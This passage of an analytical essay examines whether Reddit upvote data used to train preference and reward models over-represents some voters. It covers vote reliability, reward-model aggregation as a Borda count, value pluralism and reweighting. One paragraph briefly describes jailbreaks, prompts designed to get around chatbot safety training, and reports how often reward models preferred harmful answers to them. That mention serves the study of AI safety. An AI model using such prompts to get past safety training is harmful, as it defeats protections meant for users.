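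The best evidence here on who stays comes from *Brexit Means Brexit* (Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 871,000 submissions from November 2015 to February 2021 on r/Brexit, a forum about Britain's departure from the European Union. Whether people remained active depended on how engaged they were, not on which side they took. That counts against the idea that one side drove the other out of this forum. But those who stayed were an unrepresentative minority, and their existing position was the best predictor of their later one. Those who left probably included many who were less interested in the subject, and their votes might have rewarded less partisan comments.

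People who leave one forum can stay active elsewhere on Reddit. Of the 58 people in Zhao and colleagues' survey, 54 were active in more than one community. Participants saw opposition to abortion as a minority position in r/politics and r/news but as the majority position in r/conservative. Someone who gives up on r/politics can keep voting in r/conservative, but a dataset will include those votes only if its builder samples that forum too.

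## Do labels and models carry the voters' tastes?

A skew among voters affects a language model only if votes reflect taste as well as luck and a model trained on those votes learns that taste. Nobody appears to have traced the whole process, from a voter's background to a label in SHP to a trained model's behaviour. Researchers have tested separate steps, some much more directly than others.

### Do scores match what people like?

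One way to check a score is to hide it, show people the same posts and ask which they prefer. *GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) did this with an online game that showed players two images from the same subreddit, with titles but without scores. Players chose the image they preferred. They also guessed which had received more votes on Reddit, a question the researchers included mainly to make the game fun. In early 2017, 2,660 people made 20,674 judgments on 400 pairs, about 50 per pair.

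Most players preferred the higher-scoring image in 68% of the pairs, with a margin of error of 4.6 points, compared with the 50% expected by chance. That figure rose to nearly 90% when one image was in the top 5% of its subreddit and the other was in the bottom half, although few pairs were that far apart. The researchers concluded that score differences within the top quarter of a subreddit weren't meaningful.

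This supports the Stanford team's advice to keep only SHP pairs with a large score ratio, but a ratio of 2 isn't always a large gap in this sense. In a busy subreddit, comments with scores of 400 and 800 might both be in the top 1%.

Scores were much worse at predicting what any one person liked. Individual players chose the higher-scoring option only 54% of the time, because players often disagreed. Only a tenth of the pairs had an agreement score above 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity.

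The 68% probably understates how well scores match the preferences of a larger group. If 55% of all potential players prefer one image, most players in a random sample of 50 will prefer the other about one time in five. Some of the apparent mistakes by Reddit's voters are therefore sampling errors in the game.

Glenski and colleagues attribute most of the mismatch to Reddit's ranking and to herding, which the game removed. But the game is weak evidence about skew, because most players probably came from Reddit. Only 7% of those who answered a questionnaire said they didn't use it. If Reddit users share a taste that other people lack, the players and voters would both have it, and the game wouldn't detect it. The game also used photographs from forums that require no special knowledge, so the match could be better or worse for comments about engineering.

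Random errors would weaken a preference in the labels without reversing it. If voters prefer a certain kind of answer 70% of the time, and chance flips 32% of the labels, that answer still wins 0.68 × 70% + 0.32 × 30%, or about 57%, of its comparisons. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs can easily learn a 57% preference, so noise in the scores doesn't protect against a consistent bias.

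### Readers against editors

*The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (Böwing and Gildersleve, 2024) compares how two groups judge the same comments, which bears more directly on whose taste a vote records. It studies the forum of the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, where registered readers can vote comments up or down, and editors, community managers and some volunteers pin comments they consider especially valuable. The dataset covers 1.2 million comments on articles from September and October 2022.

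For each discussion with p pinned comments, the researchers took the p comments with the most upvotes and measured how far the two lists overlapped. If k comments are on both lists, then

overlap = k / (2p − k).

If editors and readers each pick four comments and agree on three, the overlap is 3/5, or 60%, because they picked five different comments in total. The average overlap was 59.5%, or 54.8% when the researchers ranked comments by upvotes minus downvotes. The 59.5% average means that between 60% and 75% of the pinned comments were also among the readers' favourites, depending on how many comments editors pinned in each discussion. An earlier study of the *New York Times* found an overlap of only 17.2%, so the gap between editors' and readers' choices seems to vary a lot between forums.

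Editors and readers at *Der Standard* both favoured positive comments and well-known commenters, but they differed more over style. A one-standard-deviation increase in vocabulary variety was associated with 73% higher odds of a comment being an editors' pick, but a slightly lower ratio of upvotes to downvotes. Addressing someone as "you" was associated with 24% higher odds of a pick and a vote ratio one-fifth lower. Readers also preferred shorter, simpler comments that stayed close to the article. These results are adjusted for other measured features but do not come from an experiment.

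The two sets of judgments also weren't independent. Readers see pinned comments first, and editors are more likely to notice popular ones. Böwing and Gildersleve therefore think the real gap is at least as large as the one they measured.

Editors have a different job from voters, which includes keeping a discussion civil and worth reading, so their choices shouldn't be treated as the correct answer or the voters as biased for disagreeing. The same person might upvote a sarcastic comment as a reader but decline to pin it as an editor. The study doesn't include the demographics of either group, but it cites earlier research on the same site, where women were 45% of readers and only 20% of active commenters. Most of the voters may be men too, but the researchers had no data on their gender.

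### What Reddit votes reward

Labels could also reflect a distinctive taste if Reddit voters favor different qualities from those favored in other training datasets' feedback. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, compared seven datasets without deciding in advance which qualities to look for.

The method converts each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one response's list from the other's. The result contains information about how the two responses differ, but a person can't read it. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, only about four of which are active for a typical pair. This restriction pushes each feature towards representing one recognisable difference, such as the use of slang.

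A language model then looks at five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes what separates the responses. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard it if its judgments don't match the feature's values. Finally, they estimate how the feature relates to the label:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βz + γℓ)).

Here z is how much more strongly A shows the feature than B does, and ℓ is the difference in length. A positive β means responses with the feature tend to win, even after accounting for length. The constant α and the weight γ are also fitted to the data. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, which is easier to interpret.

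The Reddit pairs came from *SHP-2*. Movva and colleagues kept only pairs in which the winner had at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser, and they took at most 1,000 pairs from each subreddit. They compared these with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices between chatbot answers, and PRISM, whose participants discussed contentious subjects with 21 language models.

| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate |
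|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |
| Reddit | Gives a joke or one-liner instead of advice | +3 points |
| HH-RLHF | Keeps a neutral tone, without profanity | +14 points |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone, without partisan language | +9 points |

Each dataset had its own autoencoder and its own features, so these figures aren't exact opposites. A comment can be informal without being profane. The researchers therefore had a language model look for the same features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Flippant jokes helped a response win on Reddit and hurt it in HH-RLHF. In PRISM, the preference against an informal tone was the strongest effect of any feature they compared.

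Humour is still a minor part of what Reddit's voters reward. Concise, direct advice raised a comment's win rate by 31 points, and a long explanation or personal anecdote by 29. A curt, dismissive quip lowered it by 3 points, so the type of joke matters too. In all the datasets, people preferred direct answers that stayed on topic. Training a model on Reddit votes would mostly reward useful answers and, to a lesser extent, a casual manner.

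This comparison is better evidence than Goyal and colleagues' keywords that voters favour jokes, because it includes the losing comments, while the keywords came only from successful ones.

A model can learn these preferences. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset and tested it on pairs it hadn't seen. The Reddit model scored 0.833, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was the highest score among the five datasets they analysed most closely. Keeping only pairs with a clear winner probably helped. It is reasonable to guess that a chatbot trained on the Reddit pairs would joke more, but they didn't train one.

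The estimates are also correlations. Funny comments may win because funny people write better answers in general. A reward model could still learn to favour jokes, since a feature only has to predict the label, whether or not it caused anyone to vote.

### Voters, authors, topics and interface

It is tempting to conclude that Reddit's voters are more fond of jokes than other people, but the comparison can't establish that. Movva and colleagues write the process behind a preference dataset as a product of three probabilities:

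P(prompt) × P(two responses | prompt) × P(label | prompt and responses).

The first depends on what people ask about, the second on who or what writes the answers, and the third on who judges them and under what conditions. Reddit differs from HH-RLHF and PRISM in all three.

People asked PRISM's models about subjects such as abortion and religion, where a flippant answer is more likely to offend than in a reply to a baking question. Reddit's answers come mostly from people, while the other two datasets contain answers from language models, whose jokes may be worse. Reddit users also choose what to read, can see other people's reactions and vote without instructions, whereas annotators compare two answers because a researcher asked them to. The same person could therefore enjoy a joke on Reddit but mark it down as an annotator.

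Voters on LMArena, a website where visitors choose between two chatbot answers, also favoured informality and flippant jokes. Language models wrote those answers, so the effect doesn't require human authors, and some of the explanations above are less likely to be sufficient on their own. The similarity might arise because LMArena and Reddit both rely on people who choose to vote, or because of the kinds of questions people ask there.

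Preferences in these datasets are easy to misread. Another dataset in the study, Community Alignment, collected choices between answers written to express different values. Mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. The annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant answers, because the researchers found examples that brought up sustainability where nobody had asked about it, such as in reply to a request for elegant outfits for a formal event. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Reddit voters' apparent liking for jokes could likewise have more to do with the questions than with their tastes.

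Unlike SHP, Community Alignment records who made each choice, along with that person's country, age, gender, education and politics. Movva and colleagues used this information to test whether groups wanted different things from answers to the same kinds of prompts, and found that preferences differed on some features. For example, the preference for lists over paragraphs varied with age, gender and education, and the reaction to sustainability varied with country and politics.

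Nobody can repeat that analysis on SHP without data on its voters, and no study found so far connects the voters' demographics to the dataset's labels. A researcher could get closer by using the GuessTheKarma design to show pairs of SHP comments, without scores, to regular Reddit voters and to a random sample of the public. Because both groups would see the same comments, instructions and screen, any consistent difference between their choices would have to come from who was judging.

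### Training on one group's ratings

For models, the closest equivalent to this experiment used paid raters instead of Reddit voters. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five chatbot responses on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the responses came from one pool of 1,761 on gender-related subjects, so topics and authors couldn't explain differences between groups of raters.

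The raters disagreed on 85% of the responses. Men found the responses less toxic than women did, and conservative and Black participants found them more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did, respectively.

To test whether such differences affect a model's answers, the researchers trained one version on ratings from women and another on the same number of ratings from men. They did the same for liberals and conservatives and for White and Black raters, and repeated each comparison with seven language models. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. GPT-4o mini then scored the trained models' answers.

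The models differed depending on whose ratings they were trained on. Training on liberals' ratings produced answers that scored 4.9 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than training on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White and Black raters' ratings differed by 4.6 points. Training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 3.5 points lower than training on men's. (The paper's introduction gives the three gaps as 5.0, 4.7 and 3.4 points.) In each comparison, the model with the better score was trained on ratings from the group that judged the original responses more harshly.

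The researchers also varied the technical choices:

| What changed | Difference in the result |
|---|---|
| Liberal or conservative raters | 4.9 points of emotional awareness |
| White or Black raters | 4.6 points of emotional awareness |
| Female or male raters | 3.5 points of toxicity |
| Five-point or yes/no ratings | 4.4 points of toxicity |
| All ratings kept, or a majority vote | 8.4 points of toxicity |
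| DPO, or an alternative training method, GRPO | 13.9 points of toxicity |

Changing the rating scale mattered about as much as changing the raters. The training method and the treatment of disagreement mattered more. Keeping all the ratings worked better than taking a majority vote, which leaves less data. Averaging the ratings for each response worked almost as well as keeping them all, even though it also reduces them to a single value. Discarding information about disagreement therefore seems to worsen results apart from any effect of having less data. SHP's binary labels also discard this information.

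The group effects would also be smaller in a dataset like SHP, which mixes groups, because each model learned from only one group. If effects scale with a group's share of the ratings, going from 50% to 70% men would change toxicity by 0.2 × 3.5, or 0.7 points. That assumption may fail for vote-based labels, where a modest majority can decide every pair on which the groups disagree.

If GPT-4o mini, the judge, happens to score emotional awareness more as White liberals would, models trained on White liberals' ratings will score higher without being better for everyone. Ali and colleagues found 85% agreement between its scores and those of human experts, but the experts' own backgrounds may have affected their scores. The size of these effects also may not carry over to Reddit votes on baking advice, because the people on Prolific were answering explicit questions about gender-related responses.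 Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that who gives the feedback has no effect on a model.

### Whose writing passes a filter?

Votes can also affect a model before anyone compares two answers, by helping to define good writing. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examined this using a replica of the filter that OpenAI used to choose web pages for GPT-3 in 2020. The test is now dated, but it measured something that people often guess at when they argue about filters.

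The filter learned to distinguish a random sample of the web from three sources of supposedly good text: Wikipedia, a collection of books, and OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's Reddit-based dataset. It then gave each new document a probability of being "high quality", based on its words and short phrases.

Gururangan and colleagues ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers and compared each school's average score with data about the school and its area. A rise of one percentage point in the score went with any of the following, when the other factors stayed the same:

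- 14 points more of the county's population living in urban areas;
- 17 points more of the local adults holding a college degree;
- a doubling of local home values;
- a quadrupling of the number of students.

Each effect is modest, but they add up. A school in an entirely urban county, where 60% of local adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, would score about 11 points higher than a school of the same size and type in an entirely rural county, where 20% have degrees and a typical home costs $200,000. These factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so many poor rural schools must have outscored rich urban ones.

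Subject matter had larger effects. Among opinion pieces, one entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and one about sports scored 25 points higher. Using "I" or "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points. Some of this is to be expected, since the filter was trained partly on news. The BBC, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* supplied more of OpenWebText than any other sites, and 1% of its domains supplied 75% of its documents.

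The filter's quality scores had little to do with factual accuracy, since articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets received similar scores. On essays from an English proficiency exam, the scores were only weakly related to the examiners' marks and much more strongly related to the essay question.

The study can't show how much of this came from Reddit's voters, because OpenWebText was only a third of the filter's good examples. The rest came from Wikipedia and published books, whose authors are also unrepresentative. The school articles came only from newspapers that used one website template, and the demographic data describe neighbourhoods and counties, not the students who wrote the articles. Gururangan and colleagues also describe Reddit's users with Pew's 2016 figures, which cover only those who got news on the site.

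Training one filter on each of the three collections and running all three on the school newspapers would isolate OpenWebText's contribution. Even then, a low score for a rural student's article wouldn't mean that Reddit users had read similar writing and disliked it, because the votes behind OpenWebText were for links, often to professional journalism.

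## What does the skew mean for value pluralism?

Ali and colleagues' experiment showed that a model can pick up the outlook of the people who rate its answers. Whether that is bad for pluralism depends on what "pluralism" means. Philosophers use the word both for a claim about values and for a fact about disagreement, and AI researchers use it for a goal in designing models. A skew among Reddit's voters has almost no bearing on the claim about values, but it matters a good deal for the other two.

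### Many values or many opinions

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values that don't reduce to one. Its best-known defender is the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* he contrasts a person who believes in always telling the truth with one who thinks the truth is sometimes too painful. They can talk it over and still find that their aims are incompatible. Berlin adds that values can also clash within one person, and that this doesn't mean one of them is false.

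According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, Berlin thought that people can understand each other's values and that some values hold for everyone. He rejected relativism, which he thought would treat a disagreement about human sacrifice as a matter of taste, like one about milk in coffee, with nothing to discuss. He also called values incommensurable, though it isn't clear how strongly he meant it. On a moderate reading, no single scale measures all values, but people can still reason about which should come first in a particular case. On a radical reading, they can't compare values at all.

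A reward model can put every answer on a single scale without denying value pluralism, at least on the moderate reading. A label records which of two comments voters preferred under one post, and someone who believes in many values still has to choose between comments. It would be a mistake to treat the rewards as a fixed exchange rate between, say, honesty and kindness that applies in every situation. Either way, whether there are several basic values doesn't depend on how representative Reddit's voters are.

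Whether people disagree about values is separate from whether there is more than one basic value. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1997) described "the fact of reasonable pluralism", meaning that citizens of a free society will normally hold conflicting religious, philosophical and moral doctrines that are nonetheless reasonable. They could disagree like this even if there were only one basic value, because they might not agree on what it was. There could also be many basic values that everyone ranked alike. Skew matters for reasonable pluralism because it affects how many people on each side of a disagreement vote.

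The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) notes that people often use "value pluralism" for both the moral view and the political one. Deriving the political view from the moral one takes an argument, and philosophers dispute whether any succeeds. William Galston argued that people should be free to live as they choose because different goods are incommensurable. *Value pluralism does not support liberalism* rejects that inference.

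### Pluralism as a goal for models

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a language model could be pluralistic. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to tell a friend that his novel is bad.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers, here the case for honesty and the case for kindness. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from whatever perspective it is given, such as that of someone who never lies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a stated population would. If that population is Canadians and 60% of them would tell the friend, the model recommends telling him in 60% of its answers.

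*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) adopts these definitions but bases them on the "inherent incommensurability of human values", which is Berlin's claim. The design goals don't depend on that claim, because a developer could want a model to match the spread of opinion in Canada whether or not any values are incommensurable.

One label per pair suits some of these goals better than others:

| Goal | What a single upvote-derived label contributes |
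|---|---|
| Overton | Helps if voters prefer comments that cover several views |
| Steerable | Helps if the label comes with a perspective, such as the name of the forum |
| Distributional | Doesn't help, because it contains no proportions |

Sorensen and colleagues think RLHF might produce Overton pluralism to the extent that users prefer it, though people's liking for assertive answers may work against it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the more hopeful view that current training already suits this goal, because longer answers typically include a few perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes using RLHF to teach a single small model to give several perspectives, so training on rewards doesn't rule out pluralism. But the rewards have to favour breadth, and a Reddit comment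 is usually one person's opinion. Movva and colleagues found that concise, direct advice did especially well with Reddit's voters, so upvotes may well favour confident answers over surveys of views.

Votes are also a poor guide to which answers belong in the Overton window of reasonable answers. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. An answer is correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds agree with it. If 95% of a forum's voters shared a view that 60% of the public holds, a developer who relied on the votes would mistake a reasonable answer for a correct one and leave out the alternatives. Rawls uses "reasonable" differently, to describe people who are willing to offer others fair terms of cooperation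 and keep to them, which vote counts don't measure.

Steerable pluralism needs labels tied to a known perspective. SHP records which subreddit each pair came from, so a developer could use it to train a model to give answers that r/AskCulinary's voters would like. It doesn't record voters' gender, nationality or age, so a developer couldn't use it to train a model to give answers that women on Reddit, Indians, or people over 65 would like.

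Training on preferences may even reduce distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues tested models before and after alignment (the training that makes a model follow instructions and people's preferences) on multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys. They measured how far each model's spread of answers was from the public's, with 0 meaning a perfect match. For American opinion, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the larger of two Llama 2 models from Meta. The distance also rose in nearly all the other comparisons. These models are now more than two years old, and the test doesn't separate the effect of majority labels from that of the rest of alignment.

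Matching a population's opinions isn't always desirable. A model that did so would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and someone would have to decide which population a general-purpose chatbot should match.

### Seventy voters against thirty

Askell and colleagues labelled the Reddit comment with more upvotes as the better one. Under that rule, consider three invented votes, in each of which 100 people upvote either comment A or comment B:

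| Votes | Score of A | Score of B | Preferred comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 for A, 30 for B | 71 | 31 | A |
| 100 for A | 101 | 1 | A |
| 30 for A, 70 for B | 31 | 71 | B |

The first two votes produce the same label, so 30 dissenters don't change it. This is a problem of aggregation, or reducing many votes to one result. Skew is a different problem. If the public would divide as in the third row but the forum's voters divide as in the first, the label favors the side that would lose a public vote.

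Replacing the forum's voters with a representative sample would correct the skew and change the label from A to B. The label would then leave out the preference of the 30 people who like A, just as it left out that of B's supporters before. That should satisfy someone who wants the majority's preference, but it does very little for someone who wants a model to reflect disagreement.

Skew changes a label only when it reverses the majority. If the public would split 55 to 45 in favour of A, a forum that splits 70 to 30 produces the same label. But if the public would split 49 to 51, a forum with slightly too many supporters of A produces the opposite one. Skew is therefore most likely to reverse labels on closely divided questions, where the label is already least informative about what people think.

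Ordinary annotation loses less information. If a developer asks the same 100 people separately and keeps every reply, 70 labels favour A and 30 favour B. The Bradley-Terry formula then fits best when A's reward is ln(70/30), or about 0.85, points higher than B's, which corresponds to a 70% chance that a person prefers A. With a single label for A, the loss keeps falling as that gap grows, so the data doesn't hold the predicted chance at 70%. If the same two groups split the same way under thousands of posts, a model trained on single labels can become nearly certain of a preference that only 70% of people hold. In practice, chance differences between posts would make it less certain. A chatbot trained purely for the highest reward will produce A in both cases.

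### What a reward model does with disagreement

Keeping every person's choices doesn't settle how to combine them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what a reward model learns when people's choices depend on "hidden context", which is anything that influences the choices but isn't in the model's input, such as the identity of the person choosing.

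They proved that a model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another answer:

Borda count of A = average of P(A preferred to X) over all the other answers X.

Suppose 60 people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40 people rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
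|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks B first, although most people prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. An answer that beats every other one head to head is called a Condorcet winner, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the Borda count's failure to always select it as a known weakness. The result isn't obviously unfair here, since B is everybody's first or second choice, while 40 people put A last. But B wins only when C is included. If moderators remove C, or nobody posts it, A beats B by 60 to 40, even though nobody has changed their mind.

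Comparisons also don't show how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot trained on customer feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. To use invented numbers, suppose 80% of customers lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grants and 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grants then gives an average benefit of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units per customer, yet 80% of comparisons go against it. A less skewed sample might not help. If low-income students made up 40% of customers, 60% of comparisons would still go against mentioning the grants.

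Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They found conditions under which the ranking is correct, mainly that the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. This might roughly hold for people with slightly different tastes in bread, but it doesn't hold for two groups that consistently disagree about abortion.

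Hidden context can come from conflicts between values as well as between people. Annotators judged which answer was more helpful in half of the HH-RLHF comparisons, and which was less harmful in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts that people design to get around a chatbot's safety training. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on helpfulness and 25.1% for one trained on both. This conflict is closer to Berlin's clash of values than to Rawls's disagreement between people, since it could happen even if every annotator thought alike.

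### Where upvotes don't fit the theorem

The Borda result assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, and that the same mix of people makes each comparison. Annotators who judge random pairs come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions, but public, voluntary votes don't.

SHP's selection rules make its pairs far from random. Reddit users choose what to read and whether to vote, which also affects whose preferences the votes record. Their votes aren't independent either, because of herding.

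Voluntary voting could sometimes help a minority that cares a lot. If the Pell Grant question came up on a forum and low-income students were four times as likely to vote as high-income ones, the 20% who were low-income would cast as many votes as the other 80%. Votes can therefore carry some information about strength of feeling, which a fixed panel's comparisons don't. But votes also reflect free time and habit, and nobody can tell from a score which of these produced it.

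The largest difference is that the theorem treats each comparison as the choice of one person drawn at random, whereas each upvote-derived label already combines many people's choices. Which answer scores highest depends on how freely people upvote. Suppose the same 100 people have the same preferences among the same three answers. If everyone upvotes only their favourite, A comes first with 61, ahead of B with 41 and C with 1. If everyone upvotes their top two, B comes first with 101, ahead of A with 61 and C with 41.

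This also gives people a reason to vote tactically. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that under the Borda count, people can gain by misreporting their preferences. With upvotes, A's 60 supporters can put A on top by not upvoting B, which they also like. Voters in SHP probably weren't thinking about training data, but some may well have wanted their favourite comment to rank above the others.

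To address hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign of disagreement. When they trained one version on helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately, the text of the answers accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in reward, respectively, but only 53% when they combined the data. Such a model learns about disagreement from conflicting labels, and a 70–30 vote that becomes one label contains no conflict. It could therefore detect disagreement between forums or between similar posts, but not among the voters on a single pair.

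The Borda count therefore describes ordinary preference training well but is only a loose analogy for upvotes. Upvote scores still favour some people over others, as every way of combining votes does, so a developer who uses them has chosen a voting rule, even if unintentionally.

### One group's norms as everyone's default

Critics of skewed feedback usually complain that it presents one subculture's norms as everyone's. Most people who ask a chatbot a question don't specify a perspective, so they get the kind of answer that the training rewarded, with no sign that another group would have preferred a different one. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that many language models "skew male, White, American, liberal, and wealthy in perspective". They don't trace this skew to Reddit, and it could have many sources. A model that nobody can steer away from such a perspective is less useful to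 people who don't share it.

*Whose Alignment?* (2026) raises a similar concern about organisations, whose policies differ for good reasons. It argues that training on aggregated preferences may impose one consensus set of values on all of them. In one of its tests, models made about equally accurate decisions even though they followed an organisation's decision process to very different degrees. Likewise, a reward model's accuracy at predicting votes might not show whether it had learned to value good advice or the habits of the people who gave it.

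How much a skewed default matters depends on what people can do about it. Larmore (1994), in *Pluralism and Reasonable Disagreement*, describes the liberal idea that political principles should be justifiable to everyone they bind, because they are coercive. A chatbot's advice about a novel isn't coercive, and the user can ignore it. Rawls applies public reason (the duty to justify political decisions in terms that other citizens could accept) to judges, officials and candidates, but explicitly not to the media or private associations. Neither argument is a reason to criticize a cooking forum for having unusual voters, but both would have more force if a government office used a model trained on those votes to decide benefit claims.

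The complaint is also weaker when the default is trivial. A default toward Reddit slang might irritate some users, but it's hard to see how it violates anyone's values. A default about how to treat an ageing parent or whether to forgive an unfaithful spouse is more serious, because many people will act on the answer.

### Knowledge or representation?

One reply is that many labels concern fact or craft, and voters who know the subject are better for those than voters who resemble the public. For example, most people would rather have engineers than a random sample of adults decide whether a steel bracket can hold a boiler. About 42% of SHP's pairs come from the engineering, cooking and baking forums.

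Suppose one answer to the bracket question is sound and another is confident but wrong. People who know the subject choose the sound answer, and 60% of everyone else chooses the confident one. If 10% of voters know the subject, the sound answer loses with 10% + 0.9 × 40% = 46% of the votes. If 40% know it, the sound answer wins with 40% + 0.6 × 40% = 64%. A representative sample would make this label worse because it would include fewer voters who know the subject.

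Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a developer could choose a jury, meaning the group of people whose judgments a model should satisfy, to represent a country, a population or a type of expertise. A jury of experts is the sensible choice for questions that can have correct answers.

It's unclear whether Reddit's voters know the subject they vote on, since anyone with an account can upvote in r/AskEngineers. Stack Exchange's reputation rule is a better filter, but a user who earned reputation by answering programming questions can still vote on cooking. Even knowledgeable voters can be a skewed sample of the people with that knowledge, so for craft questions they should be compared with everyone who knows the craft. A baker in Lagos, for example, knows about bread, including flour and ovens that most of a baking forum's voters have never used.

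Many questions also include a value judgment that expertise can't settle. An engineer can estimate the chance that the bracket will fail, but has no special authority over how much risk the people in the flat below should accept. Similarly, a doctor may know how many months a treatment is likely to add, but not whether they are worth the side effects. One upvote covers both the factual claim and the value judgment in such an answer. In r/changemyview, people often argue mostly about the value judgment.

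So the expertise reply succeeds for a large part of SHP, provided the voters know the subject, but it doesn't address the pairs where people disagree about what matters.

### Are separate forums a form of pluralism?

Another reply is that Reddit is already pluralistic, because it consists of thousands of forums that largely govern themselves. People who want sourced history rather than jokes can go to r/AskHistorians. Rawls similarly describes civil society as many associations, each with its own internal life, and no central idea guiding them all. On this view, a majority in one forum isn't oppressive, because the minority can leave and start a forum with its own rules.

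This is a fair description of Reddit, but combining forums in one dataset can lose the separation between them. A single reward model trained on 18 forums learns one reward function. It can adjust to the subject of a question, so a history question may still get a sourced answer. But when a question could have come from either of two forums with different norms, the model has to favour one set of norms or compromise between them. Keeping the forums separate would require something like Modular Pluralism, a 2024 system that *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* describes, in which a general model draws on several community-specific ones.

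Some people have no forum on Reddit. Few Americans over 65 use the site, and most of the world's population doesn't. Users can start their own subreddits, but SHP draws only on large ones, so a community of 5,000 people that governs itself well still contributes nothing to the dataset.

Other people have forums but are outnumbered in all of them. Imagine ten forums with 100 voters each, and 200 people who share an unpopular opinion. If they fill two of the forums, they decide every label there. If they are spread evenly, they lose by 80 to 20 in every forum. Whether separate forums represent a minority's preferences therefore depends on whether its members cluster, not just on how many there are. Self-silencing makes this worse for a scattered minority, because it leaves fewer comments for the other members to upvote.

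Most Reddit forums form around topics, so the second situation is common. Suppose a cook who avoids alcohol for religious reasons asks how to make a sauce. If most voters in the cooking forum think the sauce needs wine, a comment explaining how to make it without wine will get fewer upvotes than those that use it. The dataset may also include a large forum for her religion, where she is in the majority, but people there mostly discuss religion, so it will supply few pairs about sauces.

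## Can vote-based labels be made to represent more people?

A dataset builder who wants the cook's preference to count has four options: give some votes more weight, keep each label attached to the forum it came from, choose whose votes count, or ask people directly instead of relying on votes, which is the only option that can reach people who have never voted.

### Giving some votes more weight

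Pollsters often correct skewed samples by reweighting, which means counting some groups' responses more heavily so that the sample matches a reference population:

weight of group g = (population share of g) / (sample share of g).

In the earlier example, an engineering forum supplied four-fifths of a dataset's pairs and a baking forum the rest, so men accounted for 73% of the voting. A builder who wants to bring this down to 50%, and trusts the estimates of men's share in each forum (85% and 25%), needs the engineering forum's share s to satisfy

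85s + 25(1 − s) = 50.

The solution is about 42%. Each engineering pair gets a weight of 0.42/0.80, or 0.52, and each baking pair gets 0.58/0.20, or 2.9. During training, the developer multiplies each pair's loss by its weight. Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, which survey statisticians usually approximate as (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). By this formula, 1,000 pairs weighted this way provide about as much information as 520 equally weighted ones.

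The voting behind the dataset is now balanced by gender, but no label has changed. Men still decide most of the engineering labels, and the model simply learns more about baking. To change a label, the builder has to weight the votes within a pair. Suppose 85 men and 15 women each upvote one of two engineering answers:

| | Votes for A | Votes for B | Weight per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 51 | 34 | 50/85 = 0.59 |
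| Women | 3 | 12 | 50/15 = 3.33 |
| Unweighted total | 54 | 46 | |
| Weighted total | 40 | 60 | |

Reweighting changes the preferred answer from A to B. The builder of a dataset like SHP can't reweight the votes, because the scores reflect only the totals of 54 and 46.

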